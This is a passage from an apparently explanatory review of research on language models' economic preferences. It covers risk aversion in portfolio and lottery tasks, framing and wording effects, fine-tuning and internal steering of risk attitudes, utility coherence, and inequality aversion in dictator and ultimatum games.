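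Under V = μ − βR, a portfolio's value depends only on its own return and risk, but these results show that it also depends on the other options on the menu. Buchanan and Foster conclude that this instability affects choices only when the models are nearly indifferent, because the models' ordering of portfolios mostly stays the same. This is a fair reading, but it weakens the claim of stability considerably. They estimate β from menus of two, and someone choosing a pension fund usually faces a longer list with several nearly tied options. Other options influence people's choices too, which is why shops sometimes stock an overpriced item to make the one beside it look reasonable. The results therefore show that a single β can't predict the models' choices from every menu, but not that models lack preferences.

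The scores are also a poor way to rank models. The index measures shifts in odds, so a model whose choices barely respond to anything will score well. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the smallest κ of the twelve and the best score, while Gemma 4 has the largest κ and the worst score. The pattern is far from perfect (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the second-largest κ and scored 0.802), but some of the apparent stability probably reflects indifference.

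More worryingly, two models became much less cautious when the question's format changed. In a robustness check, the researchers gave the open-weight models the same portfolios in two other formats, and every estimate of β stayed positive. But in a compact table-like format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 and that of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk neutral. Llama went from the second most cautious of the seven models to the least cautious. In the worked example above, both models would switch from A to B. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

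Four of the smaller models also answered after explaining their reasoning. All four remained risk averse, though β fell by more than 40% in the two most cautious models and rose somewhat in the other two. Surprisingly, their bias towards one position grew. Risk aversion on this task therefore looks robust, but the exact β depends on both the model and the wording.

### Fifty models and five tasks

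In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 models with five tasks rather than a portfolio menu alone. They asked each question 100 times. The models had to call themselves risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving, rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, decide how much of $10 to bet on a gamble, pick one of six lotteries of increasing risk, and divide money between a share index fund and Treasury bonds. The researchers accessed the open models in January 2025, so most of the 50 are now very old.

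The models here differed in how cautious they looked. Claude 3.5 Haiku always called itself risk averse, and Baichuan2-13B-Chat always called itself risk loving. Bets on the gamble ranged from nothing to $9.56. Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 left the ranking of models fairly intact. In the fund-and-bonds task, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. In the gamble and the six lotteries, it explained between 45% and 64%.

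Ouyang and colleagues describe each model as having a remarkably stable "risk persona". The evidence that these preferences hold as stakes change is stronger than the evidence that they hold across tasks. Averaged over all the models, the risk labels they gave themselves predicted their choices in the expected direction, although in most tasks only one label, risk-loving or risk-averse, had a clear effect. Individual models can be very inconsistent. GPT-4o called itself risk neutral in 99% of its valid answers. A risk-neutral player should bet all $10 on the gamble, which returned an average profit of about 15 cents per dollar, but GPT-4o bet $3.39. Gemma-7b-it mostly called itself risk averse but chose the riskiest of the six lotteries every time, even though another had the same expected payoff and less risk.

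Some of the published figures also need checking. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B have the same averages and spreads to two decimal places on three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

### Whether alignment training makes models cautious

Ouyang and colleagues found that models placed higher in a public safety ranking tended to take less risk. The link was weak, explaining less than a tenth of the variation, and safe and unsafe models differ in many other ways. So they ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned five models, meaning they continued the finished models' training on a small set of examples. These were 178 questions with approved answers, split about equally between being harmless, helpful and honest. One question asks for help making a bomb, and the approved answer is a refusal.

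Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had started with few ethical constraints, changed the most. The table shows its average answers at the original stakes, before and after training. Higher numbers mean more risk.

| Version of Mistral | Self-rating (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Lottery chosen (1–6) | Share fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless only | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
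| Helpful only | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest only | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

All four trained versions called themselves risk averse 100 times out of 100, while the original model did so in about 40% of its valid answers. The version trained on all three sets was more cautious on every task, and bet nothing when it had $100 or $1,000 to bet. Training on a single set did not consistently make models more cautious. Models trained only to be helpful or only to be honest chose safer lotteries than the original but put more money into shares.

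Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. The estimate uses over 2,000 answers per task but only five models, and Mistral had by far the largest gain in ethics scores. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on the ethics questions, and further training did not raise its score. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size could easily differ in other models.

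The researchers then told each version of Mistral that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The original version bet $8.76 when told it was risk-loving and $1.78 when told it was risk-averse. The version with all three kinds of training bet nothing in any of the roles. The researchers take this as a sign that alignment leaves a lasting caution that instructions can't easily override. If so, training would matter more than current circumstances, as upbringing does in Inglehart's theory, and a prompt about sudden wealth might have little effect on a well-aligned model.

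Another possible explanation is that the training partly broke a small model. The fully trained version chose the second-safest of the six lotteries every time, whatever role it was given. If it had understood the instruction to be risk averse, it should have chosen the safest, which paid a certain $28. Its score also fell from 70% to 17% on a test of recognising sentiment, and from 33% to 10% on riddles. The version trained only on harmlessness followed its instructions closely, betting $9.00 as a risk lover and 10 cents as a risk avoider. A version trained on 178 bland questions about cookery or geography would help show how much of the effect comes from ethics and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

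The same ambiguity affects the study's most practical result. Ouyang and colleagues used versions of Mistral to judge, from 9,348 transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls, whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original model averaged 0.124 and the fully trained version 0.001. The researchers warn that over-aligned models could lead firms to invest too little. However, "no information is provided" also counted as 0, so a model with more training in honesty may just have answered more often that a passage didn't mention capital spending.

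*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with 30 models, identified the starting model as the base model Mistral 7B v0.1. The 2025 version still uses the word "base" but names the Instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of extra alignment on an assistant, not the effect of turning a text predictor into one.

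### From base model to assistant

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their instruction-tuned versions, and also tested a mathematics model and a small reasoning model. On a 13-question survey that financial planners use, all six scored as average in risk tolerance. The instruction-tuned versions scored slightly lower than their base models, with Llama falling from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen from 26.9 to 22.7. This is consistent with later training adding caution, though two pairs of models are limited evidence.

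Instruction tuning had a much clearer effect on consistency. Wang and colleagues had each model choose between randomly generated lotteries, fitted a wide range of utility functions to the choices, and used the best one to predict choices not used in the fitting. Guessing would be right about half the time. Instruction tuning raised accuracy from 70% to 94% for Llama and from 75% to 83% for Qwen. The mathematics model reached 74% and the reasoning model only 60%. If these results generalise, a base model's risk preferences are only loosely consistent, and instruction tuning makes them consistent enough for a utility function to describe them well.

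The reasoning model's low score counts against this account, because many of today's strongest models reason before they answer. According to the paper's summary, models aligned with human feedback also fit utility functions poorly. But apart from the two pairs, the comparison includes only the mathematics and reasoning models, and neither is a good example of training for helpfulness or harmlessness. Low accuracy could also result from noisy choices rather than a more complicated rule.

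Many of the best-fitting functions were not concave, as standard theory requires for risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster, by contrast, found every model risk averse, but their result may depend on describing options by their return and standard deviation. A prompt that mentions an "annual financial portfolio" probably leads models to draw on the large amount of cautious financial advice in their training data, whereas a bare lottery may not.

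Instruction tuning also made models' answers easier to shift by changing the tone of the prompt. With prompts written in a bold or a cautious tone, the Llama base model's survey score ranged from 21 to 31, and the instruction-tuned version's from 15 to 42. Qwen showed the same pattern more weakly. Full training had the opposite effect on Mistral, but the Llama and Qwen results are probably the better guide to commercial models, whose makers put a great deal of effort into getting them to follow instructions. Training can apparently give a model a clearer default preference while also making that preference easier to override. A model told that it is rich might therefore change its answers readily even though its default stays the same.

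### Training a model to a chosen attitude

If training sets risk preferences, researchers ought to be able to set them on purpose. Buchanan and Foster picked two values of β, 0.0001 (almost risk neutral) and 0.0045, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards each. For every training menu they worked out the gap between the scores of A and B that the chosen β implies,

target gap = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δ means A's figure minus B's, and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference between the actual gap and the target. On menus that the models had not seen, the estimates came out at 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper says that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals. By its own standard errors they lie slightly outside, but the misses are far too small to matter to an investor.

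Getting the risk attitude right did not by itself keep the models' choices consistent when a worse third option was added, which is the kind of stability that matters most for the claim of a stable preference. In an earlier attempt that trained mainly on the score gaps, both versions hit their targets for β but scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on this test, while untrained Llama had scored 0.920. The researchers then added penalties for favouring a position and for reacting to the extra option, which raised the scores to 0.948 and 0.800.

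Wang and colleagues tried a wider range of targets, including a strongly risk-seeking one and one based on prospect theory. Showing a model example choices in the prompt did not work, and increasing the number of examples, up to 40, did not help. Fine-tuning worked, and the better of the two methods was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the target's choice over the alternative. Models fine-tuned this way made the target's choice in 85% to 98% of new lotteries. A perfect imitation would have matched 94% to nearly 100%, because the targets' own choices were partly random.

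The failure of the examples is good evidence that it is hard to give a model a precise attitude to risk through a prompt, though it is easy to set a general tone of boldness or caution. But the trained attitude was also rather narrow. On a questionnaire covering several areas of life, the models with different targets diverged most on financial risks, and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social risks. The training had used lotteries about money, and it seems to have mostly taught the models how to treat financial risks. People's attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life, so this isn't a defect specific to models, but it is a reason not to treat a model's risk preference as a single trait.

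These experiments show that training can set a model's attitude to risk, but they don't show that ordinary training did so. No company is known to have chosen a β for its assistant. The caution in released models is more likely a by-product of the text they learned from and of training aimed at other goals.

### Signs of preferences inside the model

A stable preference should presumably leave a trace inside the model. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, looked for one in several models current in July 2025. They wrote prompts that led a model to answer cautiously or boldly, compared the numbers the model computed internally in each case, and found a single direction along which the two kinds of answer separated. A model's position along this "risk axis" reliably predicted its lottery choices.

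They then pushed models along the axis while the models were answering. Pushing them towards risk-seeking made them take more risk, as expected, but also lowered their discount rate, so they became more willing to wait for money. Pushing them towards caution made them less patient. Leng and Nguyen say that caution and patience tend to go together in people, which is the opposite of what happened in the models. The pushes changed decisions about sharing money only slightly, and the changes differed from model to model.

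This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as a result. It also complicates tests of simulated wealth. If one internal direction affects both risk and patience, a prompt that makes a model bolder could make it more patient as a side effect. The psychology of poverty predicts the same pairing for people who escape scarcity, so a model could appear to confirm that theory for unrelated reasons. One weakness is that the researchers found the axis using prompts that showed how a model represents cautious and bold answers. That representation may have as much to do with playing a cautious character as with the model's own default.

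Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherence well beyond money. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They gave each outcome an average utility m and a variance s², and fitted these to the choices using

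P(x over y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ converts a gap in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. The better the formula predicts choices, the more the model behaves as if it had one consistent ranking. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which x beat y, y beat z and z beat x.

They also tested whether a model values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires. Larger models came closer to this, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly matched the average utility across the possible candidates, weighted by their chances. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility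 option more than 60% of the time. Simple linear formulas could also predict much of the utility ranking from the models' internal states.

These are the strongest results for the view that models have preferences at all, since unrelated reactions to wording would be unlikely to produce so few cycles among 500 assorted outcomes. But the method hides some instability. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always says "A" counts as indifferent rather than inconsistent. A model can also rank outcomes coherently because it has learned what people generally consider good and bad. Coherence alone can't distinguish that knowledge from a preference, although the painting question helps somewhat by asking for a decision.

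Larger models also had more similar utilities, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because they learn from much the same text, which would mean that preferences come from pretraining rather than alignment. But companies also align their assistants towards similar goals, so the comparison can't show which stage is responsible. The similarity is compatible with the nearly fourfold spread in β that Buchanan and Foster found, because two models can rank outcomes similarly but differ in how much extra return they require for a given risk. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers would need to align copies of one base model in different ways, align different base models in the same way, and give them all the same lotteries in several wordings.

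## The case that measured preferences are products of wording and role

When Buchanan and Foster changed the format of their portfolio question, the β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell by more than the gap between the most and least cautious of their twelve models under the original format. If wording can matter more than which model is answering, a sceptic may doubt that β measures a property of the model. On this view, a model produces a trade-off when asked, largely determined by the prompt, rather than revealing one it already had.

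One possible cause is the layout of the question. A model computes its answer from all the text it is given, so the order of the options, the answer scale and the other items on a list can affect the result. For example, adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed choices between the other two.

Measured preferences may also depend on the character that the context suggests. A base model learns to continue text, and a gambler's next sentence differs from a pension adviser's, so the model has to infer the speaker from the context. Alignment training makes a helpful assistant the usual speaker, but on this view the model can still produce the other characters. A question set in a boardroom may then get a prudent executive's answer even if the user didn't ask the model to play an executive.

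If wording shapes the measured preferences, swapping two options could change a model's choices, even though the swap gives no hint about what character to play. The role explanation instead predicts a change when the same gamble moves from a boardroom to a sports final, even if the layout stays the same.

### How good £10 feels depends on what else is in view

The best evidence on layout comes from Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They tested nine models trained as assistants in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, in February. The researchers don't take the ratings as evidence that models feel anything.

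All ten models rated each outcome alone, in a fresh prompt. Two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also did the task in two other ways. In the memory condition they rated one outcome at a time with their earlier answers in view, and in the joint condition they rated all 40 outcomes together in one list. The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings,

rating = a × x^ρ

where x is the amount in pounds, a is the rating for £1 and ρ is the curvature. If ρ is 1, winning £10 feels ten times as good as winning £1. If ρ is close to 0, the two feel almost the same.

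Across gains and losses, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 when the two models rated each outcome on its own, 0.34 to 0.56 with memory, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated the outcomes together. The table shows what the fitted curves imply for gains.

| Model | How it rated outcomes | ρ for gains | Winning £1 | Winning £10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 0.16 | 27 | 39 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | With memory | 0.34 | 21 | 46 | 2.2 |
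| GPT-5 nano | Together | 0.98 | 1.6 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 0.20 | 18 | 29 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | With memory | 0.56 | 11 | 40 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Together | 0.96 | 4.6 | 42 | 9.1 |

If these ratings measured what money was worth to GPT-5 nano, they should predict whether it would choose £1 for certain or an even chance of £10. When it rated each amount alone, £1 scored 27 and £10 scored 39, so the gamble would be worth half of 39 and it should take the £1. When it rated the amounts together, £1 scored 1.6 and the gamble would be worth nearly 8, so it should gamble. When the researchers offered choices of this kind, GPT-5 nano, Kimi and three other models took the gamble at least 94% of the time if it had the higher average payoff.

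Some of the effect may come from the list format. A model writing 40 ratings in a list can scale them to the amounts, and GPT-5 nano's rating of 15 out of 50 for nearly the largest win available suggests that it did something like this. But the ratings moved in the same direction in the memory condition, which had no list, so the format can't explain all of it. A version about share prices gave the same pattern.

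When rating outcomes alone, eight of the nine assistants rated a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss, whereas people in a similar task rate gains and losses about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated small wins about 38 and small losses about −10. The base model showed the same tendency, which suggests that alignment training isn't the only cause. Marks and Vollberg point out that positive words outnumber negative ones in ordinary writing, so the models may have learned the imbalance from their training text. The imbalance disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi when those two models rated everything together.

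In choices between gambles and sure amounts, the nine assistants showed little loss aversion. Their lambda, the weight given to losses relative to gains, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, against a standard human estimate of about 2.25. Ignoring curvature in the value function, a person with a lambda of 2.25 would accept an even chance of losing £10 only if the possible win were at least £22.50. For the models, the minimum win would be between £8.80 and £15.90.

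The ratings did not reliably explain the choices. A formula built from GPT-5 nano's own ratings, given alone, predicted 82% of its choices, while prospect theory predicted 95%. The main exception was Kimi in the memory condition, where its choices became less regular. Prospect theory predicted only 76% of them, down from 93% when Kimi saw each choice alone, while the formula based on Kimi's ratings predicted 86%. This advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted prospect theory separately to each of the 30 runs.

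Marks and Vollberg caution against concluding that models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions, because a choice always gives the model something to compare, and comparison had a similar effect on the ratings. Their study is strong evidence against measuring a model's preferences by asking how one outcome would feel, but much weaker evidence against measuring them by choices, which were fairly orderly for most of the models.

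### The same odds in a boardroom and a sports final

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, kept the odds fixed and changed the story. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking), all of which now have successors. Each story offered three options with the same average payoff: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. The points could represent market share or disputed territory, for example. In one version of each story the points were gains, and in the other they prevented or reversed a loss.

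| Story | Chose the safe option, gain version | Chose the safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Sports final | 89% | 8% |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |

If one attitude to risk governed all these answers, the percentages in each column would be similar, but in the loss versions they range from 8% to 88%. Prospect theory predicts more gambling when people face losses. The answers fit that prediction for the final and the military crises, but for the career change they show the opposite.

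Payne explains the differences by the kind of decision-maker each setting suggests. In the three English stories about states, the models chose the riskiest option only once in about 700 decisions, which he attributes to a "responsible actor" rule of thumb. In the sports final, GPT-4o behaved like an aggressive competitor. This fits his explanation well, but the prompts also assigned the characters outright, with openings such as "You are the head coach". That makes them role prompts, so the differences between stories are weak evidence of default preferences.

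Changes in the facts explain some of the differences in results between the gain and loss versions. In the final, the score is level in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so a coach has good reason to try something desperate. In the career story, a guaranteed job is more attractive when the industry is laying people off. The border dispute comes closer to changing only the wording, and its effect is still large, but in the loss version the other state has occupied land that is rightfully yours.

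Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem as bare mathematics, and they called the three options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. He takes this as proof that the bias comes from the language. However, o3's published answers use a linear value function, which makes the options equal by definition. When he made the models pick one option, both took the certain half point in every valid answer, whether the problem was about gains or losses. Most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's study also preferred the sure amount when the averages were equal. This looks like mild risk aversion by default, which a vivid story can override. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no default.

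### Forced choices and neutral answers

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) studied cultural values rather than economic preferences, but its criticisms apply to both. It tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

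Khan and colleagues also re-examined a result from *Utility Engineering*, the study that found coherent rankings among 500 outcomes. Using prompts that made the model choose one side, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues compared lives in 11 countries using a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, GPT-4o again valued lives unequally.

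This seriously weakens the case for treating a forced choice as a deep conviction. It doesn't show that the ranking was pure noise, because a chooser who was really indifferent would have no reason to favour the same countries repeatedly. Alignment training would also teach a model to say "no preference" about nationality. Researchers could distinguish real indifference from a trained answer by offering to save 10 people in one country or 11 in another. A model that is neutral about nationality should always save the 11.

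A role prompt can change a model's answers a great deal without making them accurate. In the same paper, Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the answers were nearly twice as far from the real survey results as different countries' results were from one another.

### Reasoning models and the order of the options

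The best reply to the sceptics is that many of these failures are specific to conversational models, which answer without working through the problem at length. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of lotteries to 20 models and 360 people, varying the order and the presentation. The reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost the same way whichever option came first. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, often did not.

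The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, while those of the conversational models correlated at below 0.5. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference, because the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B fell in the conversational group and the version trained for mathematics fell in the reasoning group.

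Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past results. This changed the conversational models' choices considerably. It affected the leading reasoning models less, but smaller open-weight reasoning models shifted a lot.

The paper reports that reasoning models are also insensitive to gain and loss frames, but the two versions in its test are different choices, not the same choice reworded. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and the loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. The scoring counts a chooser as consistent only if they gamble in one version and take the certain amount in the other. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the certain amount both times gets the lowest possible score, while someone who maximises the average payoff switches and scores perfectly. A typical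 person in prospect theory also scores perfectly, because they take the sure win but gamble to avoid the sure loss. This may be why the human participants scored more like the reasoning models, which surprised the researchers.

The result on order is therefore solid, while the result on frames mostly shows that reasoning models calculate averages. In all three pairs, one option had the higher average payoff, so a model could choose by arithmetic alone. Payne's options had equal averages, and there the framing shifted reasoning models about as much as the others. On a risk scale from 0 to 2, the loss version of the sports final moved o3 by 1.64 and the thinking version of Claude by 1.68, while the other three models moved by 1.40 to 1.84. GPT-5 nano is also a reasoning model, and its ratings of £1 and £10 depended heavily on the layout. Reasoning seems to make answers more stable when arithmetic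 can identify a better option. It helps much less when the answer is a matter of taste, although those are the cases that should reveal a preference.

### Whether newer models are more human or more rational

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite trend. They asked twelve models from 2022 to 2024 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. On six questions about preferences, the more advanced large models were about 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the typical human answer, and about 23 points less likely to give the rational one. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the advanced models were about 41 points more likely to be rational.

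One of the preference questions tests framing more cleanly than the mirrored lotteries do. In one version, you have been given $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have been given $2,000 and can lose $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, you end up with either a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain amount. The question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, so the models may have been repeating a famous result.

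The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. None of the twelve models in Bini and colleagues' study was a reasoning model, so "more advanced" there means a newer or larger conversational model. The answer format also put the choice before the explanation. Ge and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more human-like, although these models were closer to maximising payoffs too. The studies also define rationality differently. Bini and colleagues accept a consistent dislike of risk as rational, whereas the benchmark in the other study is indifference to risk.

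Plausibly, increasing size made conversational models more like people, and training in mathematics then pushed some models towards calculation. Bini and colleagues found that a model's answer was about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational when the model labelled its reasoning as analytical. This is consistent with the explanation, but a model's label for its own reasoning is weak evidence. Asking current reasoning models reworded versions of the six questions would be a much better test.

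Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases through prompts. Telling the models to think as a rational investor raised rational answers to the preference questions by only 4 points, and telling them to think as an ordinary retail investor lowered them by about the same amount. If character largely determined the answers, these effects should have been bigger. But adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20. Bini and colleagues suspect that the models had too much information to handle. A system that continues text would also be expected to respond this way, because text about how people misjudge gambles makes a misjudged gamble more likely to come next.

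### Whether people would pass the same tests

People fail many of these tests too, so if sensitivity to wording proved that a chooser had no preferences, people would have none either. The $1,000 and $2,000 question is famous because most participants change their answer. Psychologists have also found that people can reverse their ranking of two things when they see them side by side instead of separately, and some argue that people construct preferences when asked rather than recalling existing ones. Payne cites an experiment in seven European countries in which participants took fewer risks in a task about health than in an equivalent one about bombs.

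Comparing models with people can still mislead, either in the models' favour or against them. The 360 people in Ge and colleagues' study seemed fairly unaffected by the order of the options, but the figures treat them as one group, so one person's bias towards the first option can cancel out another's towards the second. A single model's bias is not cancelled out in this way. People are also more loss averse when they choose between options than when they rate outcomes separately, whereas comparing options mostly made the models in Marks and Vollberg's study weigh gains and losses more equally.

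A fairer standard is whether differences between decision-makers persist when the wording changes. A cautious person may take more risks when a question describes losses, yet still take fewer than a bold person who reads the same question. Models vary in how well they meet this standard. Across Buchanan and Foster's formats, Gemma 4's attitude to risk barely changed, while Llama 3.1 (8B)'s caution almost disappeared, a difference in stability that a test with only one wording would have missed.

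Wording and role also confound experiments on simulated wealth. A paragraph about overdue rent describes a shortage, but it also lengthens the prompt and suggests a worried character. To isolate the effect of the shortage, researchers need a comparison paragraph of similar length about someone equally worried about something unrelated to money.

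## Fairness: how models split money in dictator and ultimatum games

When a reasoning model chooses between lotteries, it can often avoid questions of taste by picking the option with the higher average payoff. Arithmetic is less help in sharing money, because it shows how a player can end up with the most but not whether the player should want to. Many language models give away about half of the money when they could keep it all, whereas people in the same position give away about 28% on average. This generosity could reflect a stable and strong dislike of inequality, or it could be a product of the wording and the model's role in the game. If wording and role produce it, it should disappear when researchers describe the same division differently. In some models it does, and whose money it is seems to matter much more than how much there is.

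### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

A selfish dictator gives nothing, because the other player cannot refuse the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player (the responder) can refuse, but then both players get nothing, so a selfish responder accepts any positive amount. A selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Human proposers offer around 40% on average, and human responders often refuse offers below 20%. An offer of 40% could come from kindness or from fear of refusal. Dictators have no refusal to fear, so comparing the two games helps to separate these motives.

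*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper written in December 2025, tested ten open-weight models on an altered dictator game. Player A offers a share of the pot and Player B can accept or refuse, but if B refuses, A keeps everything. Refusal can't hurt A, so a selfish player still offers nothing. But the altered game sounds very much like an ultimatum game, and some models treated it as one. The stated reason for a 40% offer from Microsoft's Phi 4 was that offers of 40–50% are commonly accepted, which would be sensible in an ultimatum game but is irrelevant here. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, but its explanation contained a similar mistake, describing the offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing.

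As a check, the researchers also ran a "pie game", in which A divides the pot between two accounts and B takes whichever they like. B will take the larger one, so a selfish A makes them equal. Nearly all the offers were close to half. Gemma 3 therefore chose whatever earned it the most, whether that meant splitting the pot evenly or keeping everything, so it was following the rules even if its explanation was muddled.

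### What an even split implies

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for inequality aversion. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's utility is

U = x − e × max(y − x, 0) − g × max(x − y, 0)

The weight e measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player. The weight g measures greed aversion, the dislike of having more. Suppose a dictator with a pot of 1 gives away a share p of up to a half. The dictator keeps 1 − p and is ahead by 1 − 2p, so

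U = (1 − p) − g(1 − 2p) = (1 − g) + (2g − 1)p

Utility rises with p only if g is above 0.5, because giving away a dollar costs the dictator one dollar but narrows the gap by two. Beyond an even split, the dictator loses money and also falls behind, so someone with any envy stops there. The formula predicts that a dictator gives half if g is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. It can explain a gift of 30% only as noise or as an average over different people.

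Cook and colleagues estimated both weights for nine of the models, adding random noise as in the portfolio studies. They could not estimate the weights for Gemma 3, because it always offered zero. They publish the results as natural logarithms, so Phi 4's published greed aversion of 0.394 converts to a weight of about 1.48. The converted weight is 3.68 for OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They give a human average of −0.86, which converts to 0.42, and conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

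The paper appears to use the wrong human figure. It takes 0.426 from a review of earlier experiments, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), where that number is the average for envy. The average for greed aversion is 0.290, and a larger update from the same year, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), reports 0.331. Using the greed aversion average instead widens the gap between models and people.

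But the models' figures are also much less certain than they look, because different combinations of the formula's three unknowns (g, e and the amount of noise, λ) can give exactly the same predictions. The predicted choices depend only on (2g − 1)/λ and (1 + 2e)/λ, which set how quickly the probability of an offer falls as it moves below or above a half. For Phi 4, the published values are about 1.48 for greed aversion, 1.82 for envy and 0.31 for noise, but values of 0.80, 0.21 and 0.095 would fit its choices equally well.

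The distinction matters because a player with a greed aversion above 1, such as 1.48, would throw away a dollar rather than be a dollar ahead, a strange preference that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out by assumption. The dictator game doesn't test this. Phi 4's choices show only that its greed aversion is above 0.5, or above about 0.7 if its envy is not negative. That is still well above the human average, so the paper's main conclusion holds for this model, but its exact numbers aren't reliable.

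### Whose money it is

Cook and colleagues presented the game in three ways. In the first, the model divided a pot with the user ("between us"). In the second, it read a description of a bargaining game between Player A and Player B and was told that it was Player A. In the third, it read the same description and helped Player A decide. The table gives the average share the model offered when it did not have to explain itself, as estimated by the paper's regressions.

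| Model | Adviser to Player A | Dividing with the user | As Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
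| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scout offered almost nothing as an adviser and nearly half as a player. Mistral Small 3.2's offers rose by a similar amount when it played as Player A, but by less when it split the money with the user. The size of the pot had almost no effect on any model's offers.

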